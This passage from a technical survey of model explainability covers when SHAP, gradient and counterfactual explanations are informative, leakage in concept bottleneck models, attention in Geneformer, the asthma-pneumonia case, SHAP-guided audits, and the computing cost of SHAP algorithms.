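$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance of drawing a group for which the shortened list allows fewer sets of predictions. Otherwise, the auditor knows no more about how the model treats other people than she did from the 11% alone.

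Günther and colleagues prove that exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its output for files that share at least one exact value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate each of the other applicants in a tiny region and give them any prediction, without changing its output for the files that determine her SHAP values. After any finite number of SHAP explanations, such a tree could still give the remaining applicants any prediction.

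If the auditor knows a limit on the depth, SHAP becomes informative. A tree that asks at most three questions in a row can give at most eight different predictions, so it cannot make a separate exception for everyone. The researchers find the same pattern for other methods:

| Method | Uninformative when | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | trees can have any depth | the depth has a known limit |
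| Gradient (the slope of the output at one point) | the slope can change arbitrarily fast | the slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| Counterfactual | it is merely some file with a different decision, and the model can be arbitrarily complex | it is provably the *closest* such file, or the model is a tree of limited depth |

A counterfactual is a file similar to the applicant's that gets a different decision. If it is provably the closest such file, every file closer to hers gets the same decision as she did, which makes the counterfactual informative for any of the models considered. In practice, search programs find a nearby counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

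The theory sets a strict standard, because one contrived tree that fits the explanation is enough to prevent a conclusion, even if no ordinary training run would produce that tree. The researchers leave arguments based on high probability to future work. Their proofs for trees also assume that inputs vary continuously, so that no two people share an exact value, which is untrue of counts such as missed payments. The definition also treats an explanation as either informative or not, with no degrees in between. Limiting trees to 100 questions in a row makes SHAP informative, even though a tree that deep could have more than a million trillion trillion compartments. Günther and colleagues regard explanations of complex models as useful for exploring data or finding bugs, and see the problem in legal and safety-critical settings, where people rely on the conclusions they draw.

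Their remedy is to give the recipient facts about the model along with the explanation, and a design file can help with this. If the bank can show that it constrained the estimate never to fall as missed payments rise, then a counterfactual of 7% with one missed payment also guarantees approval with none, everything else being equal. Without the constraint, the auditor would have to test that case separately. This assumes the bank is honest, but a model's owner can manipulate post-hoc explanations.

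The theory can apply to glass-box models too. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP correctly recovers each input's contribution in an additive model but is still uninformative if the curves can jump without limit. By the same reasoning, the table of log-odds that explained one applicant's 11% estimate would not by itself show how the model treats anyone else. With an additive model, however, the bank can also hand over the curves, which determine the prediction for every possible applicant.

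### Hidden information in concept scores

Other architectural explanations are less complete than a set of curves. Concept leakage can hide further information in the scores of a concept bottleneck model, so the scores may not show all the model's reasons. The first stage of a model for knee X-rays might learn to score "bone spur" at 0.91 when the joint is also worn and at 0.94 when it is not. A doctor would read both scores as "bone spur present", while the second stage would use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect the model's performance.

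Comparing a model with one that receives the true concepts can expose leakage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with 158 classes and only 40 concepts, which are parts of objects. A model trained on the correct yes-or-no answer for every concept identified the class only about 12% of the time, because so few concepts cannot separate so many classes. Three "soft" bottleneck models, which pass on graded scores or lists of numbers, reached 71% to 75%. Most of their accuracy must have come from information that the names of the concepts do not cover.

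"Hard" bottleneck models pass on only a yes or a no for each concept, so they cannot carry extra information in the decimals of a concept score. They showed almost no leakage, but their accuracy on the final task was only 9% to 10%. All the models identified the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have found nothing wrong. But on photographs of birds with a richer set of concepts, hard models scored 72% to 73% on the final task, the same as an ordinary network.

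Alshami and colleagues measure leakage for each concept with a score from earlier work:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $y$ before the concepts are known. $I(\hat{c}_i, y)$ is how much the model's score for concept $i$ reduces that uncertainty, and $I(c_i, y)$ is how much the concept's true value reduces it. A positive result means that the model's score contains more information about the outcome than the concept itself does. But a result near zero does not prove that the explanation is faithful. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had by far the lowest leakage of the four designs tested, at 0.0017 against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. Its leakage was low because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts.

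A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Alshami and colleagues used an attribution method to find which pixels produced each score. On a dataset of photographs with many small labelled parts, only about 5% of the attribution fell on the part the concept named. This check relies on a post-hoc method, so it has that method's problems. For one bird model, the share on the correct region ranged from 22% to 65%, depending on the attribution method.

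*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that developers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model confined to them will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper's main example, a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts.

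Such a model may ignore its named concepts, so that a doctor's or auditor's corrections have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that this happens to some leaky models, and prevents it by changing the training. During training, the model also makes predictions from the correct value of every concept, and is penalised for any errors that remain. With this change, corrections improved the classifier's predictions. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the strict model, about as close as the match between two strict models trained from different random seeds (4.5). Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 matched.

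He also argues that when concepts are missing, even a strict bottleneck cannot fully explain its predictions, so partial explanations are unavoidable. That argument is weaker for an audit, because a strict bottleneck's concepts fully account for its own prediction, right or wrong, even if they may not explain why a bird belongs to a species. With the leaky model, the auditor would have to work out how much of each prediction came from the 500 unnamed values. She can do that only if the developer keeps those values separate from the named concepts, as Steerling's developers did with their residual.

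Some self-explaining networks for graphs have a related weakness. They explain a prediction by selecting the smallest part of the graph that is enough to identify the class. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that such explanations have zero faithfulness on some tasks. These explanations can leave out other parts of the graph that would have led to the same prediction, so removing the highlighted part may not change the prediction.

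### Attention weights as explanations

Language models and similar networks compute attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on one part of the input when it processes another. The weights are part of the computation, so they look like a ready-made explanation of it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea in biology, where researchers have treated a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

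The main test used Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of 30 million cells, and data from experiments that suppressed genes one at a time. If attention reflects gene regulation, the attention weights between the suppressed gene and the others should predict which of them changed in activity. In one human cell line, the weights predicted this with an AUC of 0.704. Correlation between the genes' activity levels, which requires no AI model, had an AUC of 0.703.

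That tie did not hold everywhere. Attention predicted the changes better than correlation in a second cell line (0.748 against 0.658) but worse in experiments that increased gene activity (0.55 against 0.65). In both cell lines where Kendiukhov ran the full set of tests, three simple statistics about each gene, such as its average activity, predicted the changes much better, with AUCs of 0.895 and 0.942. Adding attention to them changed the AUCs by −0.0004 and +0.0001. The attention weights contained real biological patterns but added nothing useful for this prediction.

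Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Switching off the 50 heads whose weights best matched known gene regulation had no significant effect on the AUC, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. The heads that best matched known biology were therefore not the ones that most affected performance. However, no experiment confirmed that these tests would detect regulation if the model had learned it.

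These results do not apply to every weight inside a model. In the mixture of experts that Chatterjee and colleagues built, the gate's weights enter the final probability directly, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. An attention weight, by contrast, feeds into many later layers, so its size alone does not determine its effect on the output.

### Which test fits which question

The dispute over attention persists partly because researchers mean different things by faithfulness. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Rudin and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that common tests measure different properties, so an explanation can pass one and fail another. One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and checks that the explanation changes. Another alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the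 prediction moves. A third removes those inputs and retrains the model.

For example, the bank's finished ensemble depended heavily on job tenure, but a model retrained without that input was almost as accurate. An explanation that ranks job tenure highly would therefore do well on a test that alters the input to the finished model, and badly on one that retrains the model without it. The first test is the relevant one for a question about a past refusal, because it examines the model that made the decision.

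Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have developed explanation methods faster than ways to judge them. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Almost a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and only 9% used explanations for regulatory compliance, so banks may do better or worse.

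Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no clear measure of progress like the one deep learning had in the accuracy of its predictions. This is their reply to the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They therefore want researchers to choose the properties of an explanation according to its use. They would put robustness first for regulatory audits and speed first for interactive debugging.

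On that view, an approximation can be good enough. A developer who suspects that a model relies on something absurd can use LIME even if it finds only six of the ten most important inputs, because she needs only one glaring entry, such as "Posting" in the classifier of religious messages. A bank that must give a refused applicant its main reasons needs a more exact method and a margin of error. A statement about a single change needs no approximation. If the bank tells the applicant that one missed payment instead of three would have lowered her estimate to 7%, the auditor can change that number in her file and run the model once to check.

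## Can an explanation reveal a badly sized model or a wrong assumption?

An explanation can match the bank's model exactly and still not show that the model is far too large for the 4,000 loans it was trained on, or that it treats a sixth missed payment as lowering risk. Whether it shows these problems depends largely on what the method uses: only the model's outputs, or also its internal parts and the outcomes of real loans.

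### Models of different sizes with identical attributions

Suppose the bank estimates risk with a formula that has three parameters:

$$\text{risk} = 0.02 + 0.02 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.01 \times \text{debt in tens of thousands}$$

An applicant with three missed payments and a debt of 30,000 gets 11%. An engineer then builds a neural network with a million parameters that gives the same estimate as the formula for every possible file. This is possible because the surplus parts of a network can cancel each other out. The bank now explains her 11% with SHAP, once for each model:

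1. SHAP replaces some of her values with those of other applicants, making the same replacements both times.
2. Both models return the same estimate for every altered file.
3. SHAP calculates the attributions from these estimates alone, so both models get the same ones.

If the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments and a debt of 20,000, the explanation attributes 5 percentage points to missed payments and 1 to debt, whichever model the bank used. The auditor can't tell from these numbers whether the model has three parameters or a million. The same limit applies to partial dependence plots, LIME with a fixed random seed, and counterfactual searches that only query the model.

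Many researchers regard it as a virtue for an explanation to depend only on the function a model computes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, which they call implementation invariance. They point out that a network with more degrees of freedom than it needs can represent one function with several sets of parameter values, and they think an explanation should not depend on which set training arrives at. A method that meets this requirement cannot detect surplus capacity.

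Even a method that reads the slopes of the model's output has this limit. Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline file $x'$, moves in a straight line to the applicant's file $x$, and accumulates the slope for each input on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the three-parameter formula, the slope for missed payments is 0.02 everywhere. With a baseline of no missed payments, the attribution for three missed payments is 0.02 × 3, or 6 percentage points. The large network computes the same function, so its slopes and attribution are the same. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that models computing the same function also get the same attributions under a variant that follows assumed cause-and-effect links between inputs, as long as the links stay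 fixed. If the analyst changes the links, the attributions can change even though the model has not.

Two other methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, break the rule. They pass contributions back through the network layer by layer, and the result can depend on how the layers are arranged. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that attributions which break the rule may carry information about the architecture. An auditor still cannot measure a model's size from one set of scores, because the influence of the architecture cannot be separated from that of the inputs.

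In practice, a million-parameter network would be unlikely to learn the three-parameter formula from 4,000 loans. It would probably fit chance patterns in the data, and its estimates might jump when debt changes slightly. A post-hoc plot can show such jumps. Queries can therefore reveal any effect of excess capacity on the predictions, but not the capacity itself. The auditor may even need to know the capacity first, as with the decision trees of Günther and colleagues. Günther and colleagues conjecture that local post-hoc explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

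Too little capacity is just as hard to detect with SHAP, because SHAP uses the model's predictions and ignores whether the loans were repaid. Suppose a weighted sum is too simple to separate two groups of indebted applicants and estimates a 10% risk for both, but 16% of one group and 4% of the other default. SHAP will still divide each 10% correctly among the inputs. Scrambling the bank's repayment records after the model was trained would not change any of the attributions.

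### Evidence that can expose a mismatch

Some importance measures do use outcomes. In permutation importance, the bank shuffles one input among its applicants and measures how much worse the model predicts:

$$\text{importance}_i = \text{error with input } i \text{ shuffled} - \text{original error}$$

Suppose shuffling job tenure lowers a network's AUC from 0.99 to 0.90 on the training loans but leaves it at 0.71 on new ones. The network relies on job tenure, but what it learned about tenure does not help it predict new loans. This is a sign of memorisation, which ordinary SHAP values would not show.

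Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, describes a related method called CellAudit. It checks separately whether an input can enter the model's calculation, whether the predictions depend on it, and whether that dependence improves them. One model was supposed to predict the response to a chemical compound, but CellAudit showed that its outputs stayed the same when researchers replaced the compound with another. The model was also no more accurate than one that ignored the compound.

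An error-based measure of one model can still fail to show that the model has too little capacity. An input the model never learned to use scores zero, even if a more flexible model would predict better with it. Model class reliance, which Bensmail also describes, addresses this by estimating the range of an input's importance across all models of a given class that predict about equally well.

With access to the weights, an auditor can get closer to capacity itself. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, studied networks that do clock arithmetic. They add two numbers between 0 and $p-1$, and start again from 0 when the sum reaches $p$. A model can store a separate answer for each pair of numbers, or apply one shared rule to all pairs. The predictions can be identical, but the two designs differ in how many independent ways the predictions can change when someone slightly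 adjusts the model:

$$\text{separate answers: } p^2(p-1) \qquad\qquad \text{shared rule: } p-1$$

For each of the $p^2$ pairs, the model gives probabilities to $p$ possible answers. These must add up to 1, so only $p-1$ of them can vary freely. With $p = 5$, separate answers for each pair allow 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes, and the shared rule allows 4. Lžičař trained an unrestricted network and one with the shared rule built in, and both were 100% accurate. Calculating how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights gave exactly 100 independent changes for the unrestricted network and 4 for the other. With $p = 11$, the counts were 1,210 and 10.

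The count describes what a network's structure allows. Untrained networks had the same counts, so the measurement does not show how much of this freedom training used. The count also depends on which parts of the model the auditor treats as adjustable. If she allows only changes that preserve a shared rule, the unrestricted network also scores 4.

A bank that bought its model may have no access to the weights. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), no better query-based method can close the resulting gap, because it comes from the restricted access. The paper recommends inspecting the weights, using a model with built-in explanations or, failing that, accepting that a post-hoc audit gives only a lower bound on fairness and cannot certify it. The same caution seems right for model size, since queries may uncover a symptom of a badly sized model, but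 finding none does not prove that the size is right.

### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

An auditor can also compare the attributions of models that the bank retrained with different settings. Bensmail made this kind of comparison on a large scale, using models trained to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples.

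Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions, using 100 divisions of the patients into training and test groups and 100 settings for each division. The settings varied only the regularisation, a training penalty on large weights. Every model had the same number of weights, but a stronger penalty keeps them small and so reduces the model's effective capacity. Within each division, all models learned from the same patients, and logistic regression with a given penalty has a single best solution, so neither the training data nor random choices in training could explain any differences between those models.

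The average accuracy was 98.4%. Models with strong penalties were more accurate than those with weak ones by only 0.21 percentage points. Bensmail then explained the models with LIME and SHAP and ranked the genes. These figures, from LIME, show in how many of the 100 divisions a gene was among the top 50:

| Gene | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HMGCS2 | 73 | 0 |
| CCK | 2 | 87 |
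| MMP13 | 100 | 100 |

Some genes, like MMP13, mattered whatever the penalty. Others appeared or disappeared with a setting that researchers usually treat as a technical detail.

Averaging the explanations did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated researchers who each tried ten penalties on ten divisions of the data, averaged the 100 explanations and reported the top 50 genes. On average, the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest single model, but the closest model depended on the range of penalties the researcher had tried. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports from a typical range. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the list combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any model they had averaged, so it did not describe any model whose accuracy had been tested.

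The choice would also affect later experiments. Bensmail had the simulated researchers use two ranges, one centred on strong penalties and one on weak ones. They set aside the genes that all the models shared, then picked ten of the rest to investigate. The two shortlists had 2.4 genes in common on average, although the models behind them differed in accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

Ten of the twelve genes most specific to the strong penalties differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most of the 30 hospitals and other sites checked, compared with only five of the twelve specific to the weak penalties. Several of the other seven seemed to identify the type of tissue. The study does not establish which genes matter in cancer, but the weakly penalised models, which had more effective capacity, may have picked up more detail that was only locally useful. This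 interpretation depends on the evidence about the genes, because the attributions alone showed only that the models disagreed.

A bank could run a smaller version of this test by retraining its loan model at several regularisation strengths. If missed payments remain the strongest input in every version, the bank can say that this finding does not depend on the tuning. If they drop to eighth place in an equally accurate model, the bank should not present them as the main predictor of default.

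The smallest and largest models in Bensmail's range both predicted well, so neither was clearly the wrong size. Surplus parameters often do little harm, as the half-sized model in Song and colleagues' ultrasound audit suggested. Lžičař's unrestricted network also lost no accuracy, but it had trained on every possible pair of numbers, so it could not be tested on new cases. An auditor who objects to a million parameters therefore has to show a harmful effect, such as worse predictions for new applicants. Learning curves, ablations and capacity-matched comparisons from the design file are far more direct evidence of this than an attribution chart.

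### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A wrong assumption about the subject matter can be easier to see than a wrong size, because it can appear in how the model treats a single input. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s research project that tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

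The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The data recorded patients' conditions and whether they survived, but not the extra care that connected the two, so the models treated asthma itself as protective. A hospital that used such a model to send low-risk patients home would have withheld from asthmatics the treatment that made their risk low.

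The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, and a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team chose logistic regression because they could correct its weight for asthma by hand.

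Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. They used records of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). It had learned the asthma pattern too, and its curves revealed two similar ones that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can repair such a term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that it raises the risk.

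The curves also gave clues about the model's capacity. Above age 100, the estimated risk fell slightly. The researchers attributed this to mild overfitting, because the data included few patients over 95 and the estimates for them varied widely between resampled versions of the model. In the original project, medical experts had grouped ages and test results into ranges they considered meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The groupings were also an assumption, and they had removed useful detail from the data.

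The readable model exposed a dangerous pattern, but only to people who knew enough medicine to find it strange. An analyst today could draw partial dependence plots of a neural network for all 46 inputs and would probably notice the asthma pattern too. The additive model's advantages are that its curves are exact and that doctors can edit them directly. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same special care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that a model scores better on such a test if it predicts the pattern. Repairing the asthma term could therefore lower the model's score.

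### Faults that SHAP helped to find

Post-hoc explanations have exposed comparable faults in black boxes. Vela and Pellicer's *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that classifies network traffic for use as legal evidence. An early version reached a macro-F1 of 0.984 using little more than port numbers, addresses and times. The score seemed too good, so they ran SHAP and found that the time of each event had the most influence. The dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack in a separate session, so the model could identify an attack by when it happened. Without the times, the score fell to 0.662. Vela and Pellicer then added an automatic test that fails if anyone restores the times.

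SHAP did not expose every fault in that system. The most accurate version on the benchmark used 78 inputs and scored 0.9992. A typical real security alert supplied only four of them, and the software filled in the rest with zeros, so the model classified a real password-guessing attack as normal traffic. A version with five inputs scored only 0.9655 on the benchmark but recognised the attack. Vela and Pellicer learned from a real case that the larger model did not suit the data available in use.

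Later, they recorded ordinary traffic from their own computer, and the system flagged all 111 events as malicious. They credit SHAP with revealing three causes. One was an input that counted events without allowing for the length of the recording, a kind of fault that an attribution can point to. Another was the lack of a separate category for some kinds of scanning. The most serious was that their software had always trained the model only to separate normal from malicious traffic, even when the data named the type of attack. SHAP scores inputs and doesn't show which labels were used in training, so at most it could have prompted someone to look. The saved record of one faulty model was more direct evidence, because its list of attack types was empty. After the corrections, the system classified about 87% of the same events as normal.

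Attributions can also guide retraining. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used a language model to predict from clinical notes which patients would go home the day after spinal surgery. Of 1,956 patients, 438 did. The notes were supposed to contain only what doctors knew before the decision, but phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" gave the answer away. The researchers removed these clues in four steps:

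1. They trained a first model on the notes.
2. They used SHAP to find the words that most influenced its predictions on the training data.
3. They masked those words in the training notes if they also appeared on a list of discharge terms drawn up in advance.
4. They trained the same kind of model again and tested it on unaltered notes.

The new model relied less on the masked words, and its probabilities were closer to the actual outcomes. Its ability to rank patients did not consistently improve, and it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Cho and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable if the earlier performance depended on clues that should not have been there. They acknowledge that some of the masked words may have recorded legitimate planning, and that a language model can sometimes predict a masked word from its context. They masked only words that were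 already on their list, so the procedure could not remove a clue that nobody had thought of. They do not report masking the whole list without SHAP, so it is unclear how much SHAP added.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A concept bottleneck model itself assumes that its named concepts cover what matters. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect some missing concepts. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North and South Poles. That person would expect moving closer to one pole to mean moving away from the other, but a diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both. The missing concept, depth, contradicts the expected relationship between the two known ones.

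One of their real examples is sarcasm in news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strong emotion goes with both. A model that knows only the first two concepts lacks the one that explains why a headline can score high on both. To detect such a gap, the researchers take a large pretrained network, which represents each headline as a list of numbers, and proceed as follows:

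1. They train a bottleneck model that finds a direction in these numbers for each named concept.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a program that looks for recurring patterns in the numbers without human labels.
3. They train a small black-box model to predict sarcasm from the same numbers, and use it to give more weight to directions that affect uncertain predictions.
4. They measure how similar the named concepts are to each other and to each unlabelled pattern, on a scale from −1 to 1.

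If $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between two named concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are their similarities to the unlabelled pattern $j$, the three are "frustrated" when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j})$$

For example, the two named concepts might have a similarity of −0.2 to each other, while the pattern has similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to them. The product of the pattern's two similarities is +0.35, which has the opposite sign to the similarity between the concepts. The pair's score is the size of the largest such product, which is 0.35 here if no other pattern gives a larger one.

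In 600 simulated datasets, the score was higher when a missing concept contradicted the known ones. The bottleneck models were also less accurate in those cases than when the missing concept reinforced the known ones, while black-box models were about equally accurate in both. Without the weighting in step 3, the same comparison did not reliably detect the problem. Adding the missing concept to the model lowered the score on both the headlines and photographs of gulls and terns.

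The evidence from real data is weak. Each comparison used ten overlapping splits of one dataset, and both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.0488$). The researchers also knew which concept they had left out, whereas an auditor would have to work out what an unlabelled pattern meant. Because the method looks for contradictions, it may miss a concept that is unrelated to the named ones, even if that concept would be useful for the prediction.

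### The model's assumption, the truth and the decision

"The model respects our knowledge of credit risk" can mean that the model uses an assumption, that the assumption is true, or that a particular decision based on it was correct. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. In the pneumonia case, they would be:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model treats asthma as lowering risk | The asthma term in a glass-box model, or the change in a black box's estimate when someone switches asthma on and off in a patient's file |
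| Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | Medical studies, and records of the treatment that patients with and without asthma received |
| This patient can safely stay at home | Her own examination and test results, and evidence of how similar patients fare at home |

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc methods show which inputs influenced a prediction but not whether the prediction agrees with domain knowledge. That is true of SHAP or LIME output alone, but in the forensic and hospital examples, people supplied the knowledge and used the attributions to see where to apply it.

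Leonelli proposes first writing the knowledge down in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. In a system that assesses benefit claims, a language model would read the documents and the Bayesian network would do the reasoning, so that a claimant could object to a specific link. The proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli says translating text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. Stating an assumption makes it easier to challenge, but a Bayesian network in which asthma protects people from pneumonia would be just as wrong as the neural networks.

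Whether an assumption is true can depend on the question. Caruana notes that the unrepaired pneumonia model works well for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally receive, and asthmatics did better under that care. A hospital deciding whether to provide the care needs to know what would happen without it. Similarly, if relatives will go on guaranteeing the bank's loans to people with six missed payments, low risk estimates for those people may be accurate. If the bank drops the requirement for a guarantor, the estimates will be too low, although neither the model nor its explanations have changed. To check this, the bank would need to look up which past loans had guarantors and compare default rates for people with and without one.

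The correctness of a single decision is even harder to establish. The auditor can check that the bank had the refused applicant's records right, used the approved model and applied the 8% limit, but cannot know whether she would have repaid, because she never got the loan. Even if she had got it and repaid, that would not refute an estimate of 11%, since 89 of every 100 such borrowers should repay. The bank can test its estimates only on groups, and it has outcomes for people above the limit only if it lent to some of them anyway. A false assumption can also lead to a correct decision. The unrepaired model might have admitted a patient with asthma and a dangerously high fever, because the fever raised her estimated risk by more than the asthma wrongly lowered it.

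## What each approach costs and what it changes in the model

Looking up which past loans had guarantors, or retraining a model at several settings to see whether its explanation holds, takes staff time and computing time. A bank that compares the three approaches on price should keep four costs apart, because different people bear them at different times:

| Cost | When it arises | Who bears it |
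|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Before launch and at every redesign | Developers and validators |
| Computing explanations | Whenever someone needs one | The department that runs the model, and whoever is waiting |
| Lost accuracy | In every decision after launch | The bank, through bad loans, and creditworthy people it refuses |
| Keeping records | From the first decision until the bank deletes the file | IT and compliance staff |

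Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly at European institutions, and found that tolerance for delay depended on the job. One participant whose work was not tied to live transactions was happy to press a button in the evening and get the results in the morning. Another doubted that customer-service staff would use a tool that took an hour. Concern about costs also varied with the scale of use. A participant whose bank used AI on a small scale reported no major costs from running explanations, while one at a larger operation said that colleagues monitored the number of requests to the model.

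Explaining a model can also take human effort that benchmarks of computing time don't measure. One participant had built a credit model and showed its SHAP charts to business colleagues, who could not read them because they were used to regression coefficients. The participant had to convert the charts by hand into descriptions the colleagues understood.

### The price of a post-hoc explanation

Suppose the bank wants exact Shapley values for a model with 20 inputs, which form $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 groups. For each group, the bank fills in the inputs outside it with values from 100 past applicants, known as the background data, and runs the model once per applicant:

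$$\text{time per explanation} = \text{groups} \times \text{background rows} \times \text{time per model run}$$

If one run takes 10 microseconds, an exact explanation takes about 17 minutes, and a million of them take 33 years. With a sample of 2,000 groups, Kernel SHAP needs 200,000 runs, or 2 seconds, per decision. Explaining a million decisions takes about 23 days on one processor.

The bank can finish in under six hours by using 100 processors, though it still pays for the same amount of computing. Alternatively, it can explain only the refusals that people question, and 500 of those take about 17 minutes. Halving the sampling error would quadruple the time for the million decisions, to about 93 days. Using 25 background rows would cut the time to a quarter, but it would also change the average that SHAP compares each applicant with, which could change the explanation.

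For a tree ensemble, TreeSHAP takes much less computation than the sampled version. Many groups of known inputs lead to the same leaves, the end points where a tree stores its estimates, so TreeSHAP can count those groups together. With 400 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6, explaining one decision takes roughly 400 × 64 × 6² = 921,600 steps. An ordinary prediction takes at most 400 × 6 = 2,400 steps, so one explanation takes about as much computation as 384 predictions, compared with 200,000 for the sampled version. If all steps took equally long, a million explanations would take about an hour. The actual time would be somewhat longer because TreeSHAP's steps are more complicated.

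This fast version, called path-dependent SHAP, uses no background data. Where an input is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training loans that took it. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), it is the most widely used version for trees, but it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

If a bank chooses to use background data, older algorithms have to process every pairing of an explained applicant with a background row. Newer algorithms process the two sets separately, so the computation grows with the sum of their sizes rather than the product. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes an algorithm that explained 3 million rows with 127 inputs against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor.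 The best earlier method took 44 minutes. The algorithm needs a preparation step that grows as $3^D$, where $D$ is the depth of the tree, which makes deep trees impractical. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces the growth to $2^D$. At a depth of 15, this lowers the factor from about 14 million to about 33,000, and the paper reports a 162-fold speed-up over the best previous method.

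*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* removes most of the remaining dependence on depth for the path-dependent version. It treats every other input as known with probability $p$ and averages over all values of $p$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 B_i(p)\,dp \approx \sum_{m=1}^{8} w_m\,B_i(t_m)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, and $B_i(p)$ is the average change in the prediction when the bank learns that input. The $t_m$ are eight fixed values of $p$, and the $w_m$ are their weights. For a tree, $B_i$ is a polynomial, and in the team's experiments eight points were enough to reduce the error to the level of rounding. On 12 benchmark models, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor.

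Some fast algorithms can produce wrong scores for deep trees because rounding errors accumulate. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speed-ups of 15 to 30 times over two established programs on text data, and it also tests whether the scores still add up as they should.

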